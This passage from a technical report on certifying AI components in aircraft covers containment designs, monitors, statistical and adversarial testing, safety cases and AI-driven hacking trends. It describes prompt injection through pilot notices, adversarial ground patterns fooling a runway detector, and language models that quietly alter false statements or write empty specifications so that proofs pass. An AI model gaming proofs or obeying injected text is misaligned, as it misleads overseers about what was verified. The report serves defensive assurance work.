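- **The right policy.** Dafny can show that the software follows the policy, but people have to decide whether the policy prevents the harm they care about.
- **Trustworthy tools.** An error in Dafny, in its translation of the verified program into Python, or in the small piece of code that passes on the model's actions could invalidate the result.
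- **A sound computer underneath.** The proof does not cover timing, hardware faults or mistakes in the operating system. Moon and Varshney cite a flaw in Linux that went unnoticed for nearly ten years and let ordinary programs take control of the whole computer.

The protection also depends on the list of actions. If it includes "run any command", even a flawless proof may give almost no protection. The policy can only refer to things that software can check, such as which tool the model used or which file it named, so the method cannot ensure that a summary is true.

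Aviation applicants can already replace some tests with mathematical proofs under DO-333, a supplement to the software standard DO-178C. Their main difficulty has been the cost.

### Proofs are getting cheaper

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports how quickly that cost is falling. With Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs, Anthropic used its model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines. A proof checker verifies every line, so nobody has to read them.

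For comparison, seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines, took 20 person-years to verify. The two projects proved different things, so a ratio of their effort would be misleading. The seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires, while Claude's proofs show that certain test programs finish without crashing, corrupting memory or failing a built-in check. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover 239 starting points in the code, inputs under 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux.

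Even this limited property would help the notice reader. Ordinary software has to unpack each notice before the model sees it, and an attacker may have written part of the notice. If a malformed notice could corrupt that software's memory, the attacker might take over the computer without fooling the model. A proof that this cannot happen supports the assumption that there is no other way out. A limit of 64 megabytes is more than enough for notices, though engineers would need to repeat the work for the aircraft's own processor and operating system.

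Writing the specification remains hard. Tolmach and Klaus warn in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that a language model can make a false statement provable by quietly changing it. In one example, they gave the model a deliberately false statement, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The model added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is never true and the statement is technically valid. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but their examples are easy to check.

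Moon and Varshney ran into the same problem. They had language models write the specifications and proofs, and in one version the models could see the program they were specifying. The program read documents from an approved list, but the policy template had no place to record documents. The closest match was its record of tool use, which came with a list of approved tools. The resulting specification left that record empty, so the requirement that every recorded tool be approved was met automatically, and nothing in the policy restricted which documents the agent could read. Dafny accepted the proof, and so did two extra checks meant to catch weak specifications.

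A regulator could identify policy clauses that reject nothing by asking, for each clause, for an example of a forbidden action and a demonstration that the clause rejects it. People should also write the policy, or at least review it. For a narrow system, it may be less than a page long.

### A design for the notice reader

The international format for notices to pilots includes coded fields for the place, the subject and the period of validity, followed by free text. Ordinary software can read the codes. The model is useful for the free text, where a notice about work on a taxiway may mention in its last sentence that part of the runway is unusable. This suggests the following design for Example B:

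1. Ordinary software collects the notices for the flight, removes invisible characters and puts every notice on a list that the pilots can read in the original wording. It turns the coded fields into restrictions, such as "runway closed until 18:00".
2. A separate copy of the model reads each notice. It has no tools and no memory of other notices. It can only fill in a form with the type of hazard, the runway, beacon or airspace affected, and the times.
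3. Ordinary software checks the form. It rejects a runway that does not exist or a place outside the area in the notice's coded field, and marks any notice with a rejected form for the pilots to read in full.
4. The software adds the remaining restrictions to those from the coded fields. The model can add restrictions but never remove one.
5. A conventional route planner finds routes that satisfy all the restrictions and leave enough fuel. The screen shows the best one, together with the original text of every notice that affected it.
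6. If the pilots agree, they enter the route in the flight computer themselves. No data connection runs from the notice reader to the flight computer.

Engineers could state the policy for steps 2 to 5 as conditions that Dafny can check. After every step, whatever the model returns, the pilots' list must contain exactly the notices received, and the planner must use every restriction from the coded fields. Any other restriction that the planner uses must concern the area of the notice it came from.

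The table shows how the design deals with possible harms.

| Harm | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model sends a route to the flight computer | Ruled out | There is no connection |
| An instruction in one notice makes the model ignore another notice | Ruled out | Separate copies read them |
| The model persuades the pilots with a false explanation | Ruled out | The screen shows only set phrases and original notices |
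| The model hides a closure that appears in the coded fields | Ruled out | The model cannot remove restrictions |
| The system proposes a route without enough fuel | Ruled out, if the planner and its data are correct | The planner is conventional software |
| The model misses a hazard that appears only in free text | Remains | No other part of the system understands the text |
| A false notice causes a needless diversion | Remains | The model reads the notice correctly, but the notice is untrue |

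The missed hazard is the more dangerous of the two that remain. To cause one, an attacker has to insert text into the specific notice that describes the hazard, which is much harder than inserting it into some notice on the route. If the attack succeeds, the planner may choose a runway that is too short because it did not receive the information that part of the runway was unusable.

Ordinary software could help by searching for words such as "closed", "unusable" or "unserviceable" and marking every notice that contains them for the pilots to read, regardless of the model's output. This would produce many false alarms, but an attacker who can only add wording to a genuine notice cannot remove the words that describe the real hazard. The search would fail against someone who could rewrite the whole notice, and it would miss hazards described in unusual terms.

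No part of this design can detect a plausible false notice. If the notice is about a runway closure, the crew can check with the control tower, where somebody can see the runway. An air traffic control centre hundreds of kilometres away may be relying on the same notice, so it may not be able to provide an independent check.

### The cost in usefulness

Restrictions make agents less capable, and the loss varies with the task. Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested CaMeL on industrial maintenance tasks that require several agents to work together. Putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the strongest two. More capable models seem to lose less performance under the restrictions, so the loss may continue to fall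 as models improve.

Most of the failures happened because the system had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. This also made some answers unreliable. When an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates, it returned data for something similar, and the system continued with the plan without detecting the substitution. In an aircraft, that could mean using yesterday's notices for today's flight, so the conventional software should check that every answer is for the requested airport and time.

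The notice reader would lose less than a general assistant because its task hardly varies. But some notices refer to another document for details, and a fixed plan can fetch that document only if engineers anticipated this kind of reference. Otherwise the system has to tell the pilots to look it up. The pilots also have to enter routes by hand, which takes time and can introduce typing errors. An airline will eventually ask for a direct connection to the flight computer, and the applicant would then have to reassess the system, because much of the protection comes from not having that connection.

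These limits keep the notice reader's main benefit, which is finding the sentence that matters among a hundred notices. They rule out free conversation, written explanations and automatic route entry, which would be convenient but would also give an attacker the most opportunities. For a general assistant, there is a serious objection that such limits would remove the reason for using a language model.

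### Approval by habit

Step 6 leaves the final decision to the pilots, but people who approve actions often stop checking them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions, and that even a careful user can miss a well-hidden attack.

Some invented but plausible figures show why. Suppose a pilot sees two proposals per flight and makes 400 flights a year, and an attacker has influenced one proposal in 10,000. The pilot will see 800 proposals a year and, on average, a harmful one every twelve and a half years. By then, approving will be routine, and the pilot will have had almost no practice at rejecting a bad proposal.

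More confirmation messages would make this worse. Asking rarely and keeping each check short would work better. A crew would need 25 minutes to read a hundred notices at fifteen seconds each, and many crews will rely on the model's selection instead. If the screen shows three notices with the important sentences marked, the crew can check them in under a minute. This works well for catching a false restriction, because the doubtful notice is on the screen, but it doesn't help with a missed hazard, because the notice describing it is among the other 97.

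The applicant should therefore not claim that pilots will catch omissions just because every notice remains on the list. It could make a more modest claim about the notices that the word search marks, if there are few enough for crews to read them all. If both the model and the word search miss a hazard, the applicant should assume that the crew will not know about it and grade the effect accordingly.

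## What testing can and cannot show when there is an attacker

An applicant who builds a monitor, or limits what a language model can do, still has to show that the safeguard works. Engineers usually start with tests, which can put a fairly precise upper bound on the rate of random failures. But that bound depends on an assumption that an attacker can break.

### The rule of three

Suppose a component fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If engineers have seen n such trials, they can ask how large p could be before that result becomes surprising. The usual threshold is a chance of 5%:

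(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, an engineer can state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. One failure in n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

The table applies the rule to the severity grades, treating each hour as a trial. It uses the earlier example's fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes, which fly three million hours a year.

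| Grade | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one test rig | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 5 weeks |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 1,000 years |

Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that nobody can test software for long enough to demonstrate the lowest failure rates. They also rejected the shortcut of writing several versions of a program, testing each for a shorter time and multiplying their failure rates. The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and demonstrating independence would take just as much testing.

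Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If someone starts with almost no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing, they should put the probability that it runs another s hours without failing at t/(t + s). A billion hours without a failure therefore gives only a 50% chance of another billion.

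### The assumption about future inputs

The rule of three also assumes that inputs in service will resemble the tested ones. Engineers can try to ensure this for weather by testing in every season and at many airports, but they cannot ensure it for attacks, because the attacker chooses the input after testing ends.

Suppose the runway detector in Example A completes 30 million test approaches without a dangerous error. The rule gives a limit of one dangerous error in ten million approaches. That limit applies only to ordinary approaches, because none of the test approaches included a pattern designed to fool the detector. At a runway with such a pattern beside it, the detector might fail every time.

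Testing for longer would only add more ordinary approaches, and adding random patterns to the test images would not help much. If one random pattern in 10¹² fools the detector, a test with a million random patterns will almost certainly find none. An attacker with a copy of the detector can find one that works in an afternoon by improving a pattern step by step.

### A statistical certificate for AI

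Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate for neural networks based on random testing. They argue that no major AI law specifies an acceptable failure rate or a way to check that a system meets it. Their procedure has two stages. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input changes that the system must tolerate, ε. Then the developer uses two existing statistical methods, RoMA and gRoMA, to test the network against those numbers:

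1. Draw a random set of inputs of one kind, such as images of pedestrians, and keep those that the network classifies correctly.
2. Make many randomly altered copies of each input, with no change larger than ε.
3. Run the network on every copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong answer.
4. Check whether these scores follow a bell curve. If they do not, apply a mathematical transformation and check again.
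5. Use the curve to calculate how likely a random change is to push a wrong answer's score past a set threshold.
6. Average the results over all the inputs and add a safety margin, using a formula called Hoeffding's inequality.
7. Issue the certificate if the total is no higher than δ.

The tester needs no access to the network's weights, so an outside body can repeat the test and may refute the certificate.

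Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with a car's emergency braking system, which has to recognise pedestrians. They set δ at 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, with 99% confidence, and consider glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise in the sensor. The example includes no measurements of a real network.

A developer would struggle to reach that target. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3/m² inputs for a margin of m with 99% confidence. For m = 10⁻⁹ that is 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take 73,000 years at a million images a second. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative. A test that only counted failures would need about 4.6 billion images, provided it found none. The developer would also have to convert a probability per image into a rate per hour, and a camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour.

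The bell curve in steps 4 and 5 is a further difficulty, because the scores can fit it well within the sampled range and depart from it further out. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the middle of the curve, while a thousand altered copies will typically reach only about three. According to Levy and Perl, RoMA's estimates came within 1% of the exact answer for small collision-avoidance networks, and within 0.17 percentage points for a language model reading text with random typing errors. An error of 0.17 percentage points is small enough to distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of 6%, but it is more than a million times the braking system's target.

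Even a certificate that met the target would not show that a system is safe from an attacker. Levy and Perl state that it measures ordinary reliability and does not quantify the risk from coordinated adversarial attacks. They also warn that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, so an unsafe system can be certified.

Their method of dividing up the permitted risk makes the problem easy to see. Each source of trouble i gets a limit δᵢ and a weight ωᵢ for how often the system encounters it. The sum of the products ωᵢδᵢ must not exceed the total permitted risk δ. The numbers in this table are invented.

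| Source | Weight | Permitted failure probability | Contribution | Contribution if an attacker causes constant glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 1 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Glare | 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Scratches | 0.01 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Total | | | 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ |

Someone who points a lamp at the camera raises the weight for glare from 0.1 to 1, and the total rises to 4.6 times the limit. Even this is an underestimate, because it assumes ordinary glare. An attacker would look for the angle and brightness most likely to make the network fail, and the permitted failure probability for glare would no longer apply.

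Levy and Perl suggest that developers could use the certificate as evidence under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act. It could help show compliance with the requirements on accuracy and ordinary robustness. But Article 15 also covers adversarial examples, so the developer would need separate evidence for those.

The method suits the notice reader in Example B less well. Levy and Perl report that when researchers altered single letters at random, a language model's scores often failed the bell-curve test. They also cite work in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time when the form of the request changed slightly. Notices to pilots vary in form even without an attacker, so an applicant should test how such changes affect the notice reader.

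### What adversarial testing can establish

In adversarial testing, people or programs search for inputs that make a component fail. A successful attack proves that the weakness exists, and its success rate is the minimum an attacker with the same access could achieve. If testers fool a detector in 30% of their attempts, such an attacker can do at least as well by copying them.

A failed search proves much less. For example, Anthropic's testers succeeded in none of 110 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 2.7% on the attack success rate. That limit would apply to similar scenarios and the same attacks, but not to an attacker with a better method. There is no random sample of future attackers from which to calculate a limit that covers better methods.

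Testing can also help an assessor estimate how much time and money an attack takes, which matters because aviation's security method rates attacks by difficulty. Suppose testers with a copy of the detector need six weeks and €20,000 to produce a pattern that works. The easiest attack then takes at most that much time and money, and someone may find an easier one next month. If the testers give up after six weeks, the assessor learns only that these people did not find an attack in that time. A useful test report therefore states how much time and money the testers spent, what they knew about the component, whether they had a copy of it and whether they adapted their attacks to its defences.

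Testing is most informative about containment, because engineers can leave the network out of the test. To test the monitor in Example A, they can disconnect the detector and send false positions directly to the autopilot, without having to find a picture that would produce each one.

There are far fewer possible positions than possible pictures. An engineer might simulate sideways errors from −50 to +50 metres in half-metre steps, starting at any of 60 moments in the approach and growing at any of 20 speeds. A computer can run all 201 × 60 × 20 = 241,200 of these approaches. The simulations do not cover everything, because an attacker could also make the error change direction or come and go. But they are a good check on a mathematical proof of the switching rule, because they can expose a wrong assumption about how the aircraft responds.

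Randomly chosen errors are a poor test of a monitor, because an attacker would choose an error just below its detection threshold. If the monitor catches all 3,000 randomly chosen errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on its miss rate at 95% confidence, but only for errors of that kind. Testers should concentrate on errors near the threshold and falsify the monitor's own inputs at the same time. A test with false satellite signals could have revealed that flight computers would reject good ground beacons.

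For Example B, engineers can replace the language model with a simple program that returns bad answers on purpose. It might name a runway that does not exist, return a place outside the notice's area, produce endless text or return nothing. After each answer, they check that the pilots still have every original notice and that the planner still uses every restriction from the coded fields.

The same program can report "no hazard" for a notice that describes a shortened runway. Crews in a simulator then plan a flight using that report, and the applicant counts how many of them notice the omission. This measures the effect of the worst remaining attack on Example B without anyone inventing the attack. The crews should not know which session contains the omission, because if they knew, they would search harder than on an ordinary working day.

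### Duties after approval

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that a one-time, irrevocable certificate cannot limit an attacker who acts only after the regulator issues it. Somebody therefore has to keep monitoring the component in service, and the regulator needs the power to withdraw the certificate.

Aviation already has a standard for security in service, ED-204/DO-355. It covers areas including how airlines handle aircraft software and digital certificates, who may connect equipment to the aircraft's networks, staff training and what to do after an incident. These measures mostly protect against people who tamper with the aircraft or its software. An airline could follow all of them and its aircraft could still land beside a field that someone has painted to mislead the AI component.

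The European Union has also introduced Part-IS, a set of rules on information security for aviation organisations. Its two regulations became applicable on 16 October 2025 and 22 February 2026, according to EASA. The first covers organisations such as aircraft manufacturers and airports, and the second covers airlines, maintenance companies and air navigation services, among others. Unlike AMC 20-42, which concerns the security of the product, Part-IS concerns how these organisations manage security risks every day.

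The table lists five tasks from EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.D.OR* (2025), its guidance on the first regulation, and what each could mean for the manufacturer of the runway detector.

| Task | Possible meaning for the runway detector |
|---|---|
| Identify and review security risks | Repeat the estimate of attack cost when somebody publishes a new method |
| Detect security events and identify those related to safety | Collect the monitor's rejections from every aircraft and look for clusters |
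| Report to outside bodies | Tell the authority and the airlines about a suspected pattern |
| Carry out measures notified by the authority | Help airlines switch the detector off at one runway, or everywhere |
| Correct failings that the authority finds | Repair a reporting process that missed an attack |

An organisation that poses no security risk to flight safety can ask for an exemption from parts of these rules, though EASA still expects it to watch for changes in the threat. But Part-IS concerns information security, and a painted field may not count as an information security matter, just as it probably doesn't under the product rules. A regulator that approves the detector should therefore explicitly require the reporting of suspicious scenes as a condition of approval.

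Statistics are useful again at this stage because a monitoring team looks for departures from chance. Suppose the detector's monitor wrongly rejects one ordinary approach in 10,000, and 40 of the fleet's aircraft land on a particular runway each day. The expected number of wrong rejections there is 0.004 a day, and the chance of two or more on the same day is about 8 in a million. If the fleet uses 125 such runways, chance alone will produce a double rejection at one of them about once every three years. A double rejection does not prove an attack, because low sun or fresh markings could also affect several aircraft at once. But it is rare enough that the airline can stop using the detector at that runway and send someone to inspect it.

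A careful attacker would keep the error below the monitor's threshold and cause no rejections. The aircraft should therefore record, on every approach, how far the detector and the monitor disagree. A steady difference of eight metres at one runway would be visible in the records within a day or two.

The approval should also list events that require the applicant to repeat the security assessment:

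- a researcher demonstrates an attack on this or a similar model at a much lower cost than the assessment assumed;
- somebody publishes or steals a copy of the model;
- rejections or disagreements cluster at one place or time;
- another aircraft system begins to use the component's output;
- a fixed date passes, even if nothing has happened.

If the new assessment reveals an unsafe condition, regulators can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order that could require airlines to switch off the component. Regulators will do this more readily if the aircraft can keep flying without it. So before approval, an applicant should have to show that airlines can operate safely for months with the component off.

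### How quickly a rating of "difficult" can expire

AI is reducing the skill, time and money needed to attack computer networks, and a rating of "difficult to attack" depends on all three. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models on simulated company networks. In spring 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete a 32-step attack that no earlier model had finished, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts on a small, weakly defended network.

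AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the NCSC, the UK's cybersecurity agency. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the hardest, Zero Energy, had gone through threat analysis and a security review of its design, and that AISI had planted no way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into it without human help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

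The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. It also tested only breaking into a company network, so it provides no evidence about painted patterns or aircraft computers.

An attacker may try to get past the conventional protections around an AI component, for example by reaching the aircraft through a manufacturer's software server or breaking into the office that publishes notices. Suppose an assessor in April 2026 rated such an attack as difficult because it would take a skilled team several weeks. By December, that reason no longer justified the rating. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that the NCSC considers cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

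The choice of test also affects the rating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measured attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category. Yet GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy, a different kind of target, every time. An assessor who had seen only the top-category result might have concluded that the best-protected systems were still safe from these models.

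AISI also estimates how long a cybersecurity task, measured by the time a human expert would need, a model can complete with 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. If an applicant completes its security assessment two years before approval, the tasks that attackers' models can complete would be eight times as long by approval at the first rate, and about 34 times as long at the second. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue, but at the second rate, task length could grow sixfold even between annual reviews.

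Developers' safeguards delay the spread of these abilities, because most people can use the strongest models only with safeguards on. But anyone can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. AISI found that downloadable models lagged in cybersecurity by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, though it did not know whether they would match the most recent jumps. Attackers already use such models. In November 2026, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks assisted by AI, and *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes cheap, capable open models as one reason attacks are getting cheaper. The NCSC added that none of the exploited weaknesses were new. Attackers are doing familiar things faster and more cheaply, which undermines difficulty ratings based on time and cost.

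Some protections hold however much effort an attacker makes. If no data connection runs from the notice reader to the flight computer, a better hacking model does not create one. A correct proof that software enforces its policy also still applies, as long as its assumptions hold. An assessor should record which protections rely on an attack taking too much effort, set an expiry date on their ratings, and avoid using these protections as the only barrier to a catastrophe.

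### One model in every aircraft

Flying hours from a whole fleet are good evidence about random hardware faults, because each aircraft has its own hardware, but much weaker evidence about attacks, because every aircraft carries the same model. Installing the detector on ten aircraft first does not solve this. The airline may discover ordinary faults that way, but an attacker can wait until all 1,000 aircraft have the detector.

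Once an attack works, the number of approaches exposed depends on how quickly airlines respond. Suppose someone lays patterns beside ten runways, each with 40 landings a day by aircraft that carry the detector. That exposes 400 approaches if the airlines switch the detector off after one day, but about 73,000 if they keep using it for six months, until a retrained model is ready.

The monitor should prevent an accident on each of these approaches, but it can break too. In the earlier example, a monitor that tested itself at the start of every approach was broken at about one landing in a million. The chance of an accident is then 0.04% over 400 approaches and about 7% over 73,000. Containment therefore works much better when airlines also stop using a component they know is under attack.

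### Approving a retrained model

Retraining a model changes its weights, and so changes its mistakes. Strictly, the old version's failure-free hours are no longer evidence about the new one, so the count for the rule of three restarts at zero. If the manufacturer retrains the detector every three months, the fleet flies each version for only 750,000 hours. Even with no failures, those hours cannot show that the failure rate is below 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 4,000 times the catastrophic limit.

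The military has a similar problem with timing. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) points out that armed forces buy platforms over decades but need to update the AI models on them within days or hours. Civil regulators do not work that fast. If they repeat the full approval for every version, airlines will fly with models that attackers already know how to fool. If they skip it, a hurried update may introduce a worse weakness than the one it was meant to fix.

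The work needed to approve an updated model depends on how much the safety argument relies on the model. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after every material update, which an outside body could produce automatically by repeating the test with the same δ and ε. That would be a sensible check on ordinary reliability. If the safety argument rests entirely on containment, the regulator can also keep most of the earlier evidence, because the monitor and fallback have not changed. The regulator would need to confirm that the new model's outputs have the same form and timing, that the model does not trigger the monitor more often, and that no other system has started to rely on it.

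The manufacturer should also keep every known attack and try it on each new version. Passing shows only that the retraining worked against those attacks. In the United States, makers of medical devices can ask the FDA to approve in advance a plan for future changes, and changes within the plan need no new application. An aviation regulator could approve a similar plan for retrained models, limited to changes that do not affect the containment or how the model is used.

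Each update also gives an attacker another chance to tamper with the training data or the file that airlines load onto their aircraft. An airline that can fly safely with the detector switched off can wait for the manufacturer and the regulator to finish their checks before installing an update.

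## The safety argument for a component assumed to be compromised

A proof of the switching rule, a trace of the monitor's inputs and a set of test reports do not show a regulator that the aircraft is safe unless someone explains how together they rule out an accident. Engineers in several industries give that explanation in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Regulators usually approve aircraft software for complying with a standard instead, but an applicant whose component fits no standard has to make the argument explicitly.

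### How a safety case is built

The safety argument starts with a claim, such as "the runway detector cannot make this aeroplane land off the runway", and the context for that claim: which aeroplane, which runways, what weather, and how rare an accident has to be. The argument then splits the claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them directly. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf et al., 2019) lists the design, the development process, earlier experience, tests and formal analysis as possible sources of evidence.

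The argument explains why the narrow claims together establish the broad one, and mistakes in it are easy to miss. In Example A, an applicant may have flawless evidence that the monitor triggers 11.25 metres from the centreline. But the aircraft stays within 20 metres only if the speed cap, the half-second delay and the deceleration are also as stated. If the argument omits the delay, the broad claim can be false even when every test report is correct.

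Authors often draw the safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

| Element | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The aircraft stays within 20 metres of the centreline |
| Strategy (how the authors divide a goal) | Parallelogram | Treat sideways errors and height errors separately |
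| Solution (a reference to evidence) | Circle | Report on 241,200 simulated approaches |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Runways at least 60 metres wide |
| Assumption or justification | Oval marked A or J | The aircraft is undamaged |
| Goal that still needs support | Diamond below the goal | The monitor catches height errors |

Arrows lead from each goal to whatever supports it, so a reviewer can follow them down from the top claim and find where support is missing.

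### Arguing that the model meets its requirements

The University of York publishes a set of GSN patterns for machine learning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) takes developers through six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers fill in a ready-made argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to a car's emergency braking system, counts 34 pieces of evidence in a complete case.

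The top claim in AMLAS is that the learned component satisfies the safety requirements engineers allocated to it. Developers turn these into requirements for the model, some of which must cover robustness. They must then show by tests, formal proof or both that the model meets every one.

For the runway detector, a robustness requirement that covered attackers might read: "The detector shall place the runway's edges within two metres of their true position in every scene, including scenes that an attacker has arranged." No available evidence supports the claim that the detector meets this requirement. Tests cover only a sample of scenes, and proofs cover only small changes to an image. Hawkins and colleagues themselves remark that a proof for pixel changes below 0.06 reveals little about how a network performs in rain. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also found that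 such proofs added limited confidence.

An honest applicant would put a diamond under that goal to mark it as undeveloped, which would leave the top claim without support. The applicant could instead narrow the requirement to faint noise, for which there would be evidence, but the safety case would then no longer cover a painted field.

Some of the usual remedies for an imperfect model also fail against adversarial input, including majority voting over several frames. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that uses this method because its pedestrian detector cannot reach the required 80% accuracy on every frame. If a detector is right in 80% of frames and its errors are independent, the majority of five frames is right about 94% of the time. But an adversarial pattern on the ground appears in all five frames, so the errors it causes are not independent and the majority may be wrong every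 time.

AMLAS does allow engineers to place less demanding safety requirements on the learned component when conventional parts provide redundancy. They must also design the system to stay acceptably safe when the model produces the erroneous outputs they have predicted. But they cannot predict which errors an attacker will choose, so they would have to design for every output the model can produce.

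### Overarching Properties

NASA and the FAA are considering a different framework, the Overarching Properties, for software that existing standards do not fit. An applicant argues that the product has three properties:

- **Intent:** the defined behaviour matches what the people who need the product want from it.
- **Correctness:** the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
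- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is difficult to show for a neural network because engineers cannot divide the network into parts and say which requirement each part serves. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) proposes identifying every failure condition of the component and mitigating each one, either in the component or in the equipment that uses its output. The FAA published the study, but it is not FAA policy.

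The example is a hypothetical level A system that lines an aircraft up with the runway's centreline after touchdown. It has cameras on the nose and both wings, each with its own neural network. The flight management system combines the three results and announces a failure if all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

A false centreline painted on the runway would appear in all three cameras. Three similar networks might well produce matching outputs, and the system would raise no alert. The study's requirement on training data would not help, because it covers only "known non-adversarial" variations. Paul and colleagues offer the three cameras as a simple illustration and do not claim that the design resists attack. Their general rule is still useful, because it lets an applicant handle a black box's errors outside the box.

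It is hard to prove that a list of failure conditions is complete. An applicant can avoid that proof by treating every possible output as a failure condition.

### Recording what could be wrong

People who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's framework *Assurance 2.0* (2020) therefore also requires them to search for defeaters, which are reasons that would break a step of the argument if true, and to record how they answered each one. The framework also limits the argument to five kinds of step. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that a step may need a side claim to justify it. For example, an applicant who multiplies the failure rates of two monitors needs a side claim that the monitors fail independently.

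*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) illustrates defeaters with the claim that monitoring will detect every novel cyberattack within a day. Anyone making that claim has to refute each defeater, change the system so that it no longer applies, or openly accept it as a residual doubt. If the doubt is significant and they can do nothing about it, the safety case has failed.

Some engineers express confidence in an assurance case as a count of resolved defeaters, such as 11 out of 12. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that nobody has defined how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. A score of 11 out of 12 gives no grounds for confidence if the unresolved defeater is that the attacker controls the monitor's only source of position data.

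Engineers have traditionally written safety cases and security cases separately, which makes such defeaters easy to overlook. In 2013 Bloomfield, Kateryna Netkachova and Robert Stroud argued for security-informed safety cases, in which engineers review a safety case to see how an attacker would affect it. For example, two devices that wear out independently may fail together under sabotage. This method exposes the gap in a model-centred case for Example A, but it does not supply the missing evidence of robustness.

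### An argument that gives the model no credit

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, distinguish "safe AI" from "safe use of AI" and recommend the latter. They would treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and have other parts of the system check them from outside. For a component with an irreducible weakness, the argument can take the following form:

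1. The component may produce any output that its interface allows, at any time.
2. Every path from that interface to a hazard passes through containment.
3. The applicant has developed the containment to the level that the worst hazard requires.
4. The containment does not rely on the truth of any input that the attacker controls.
5. The fallback is itself safe, even at the rate at which an attacker can force its use.
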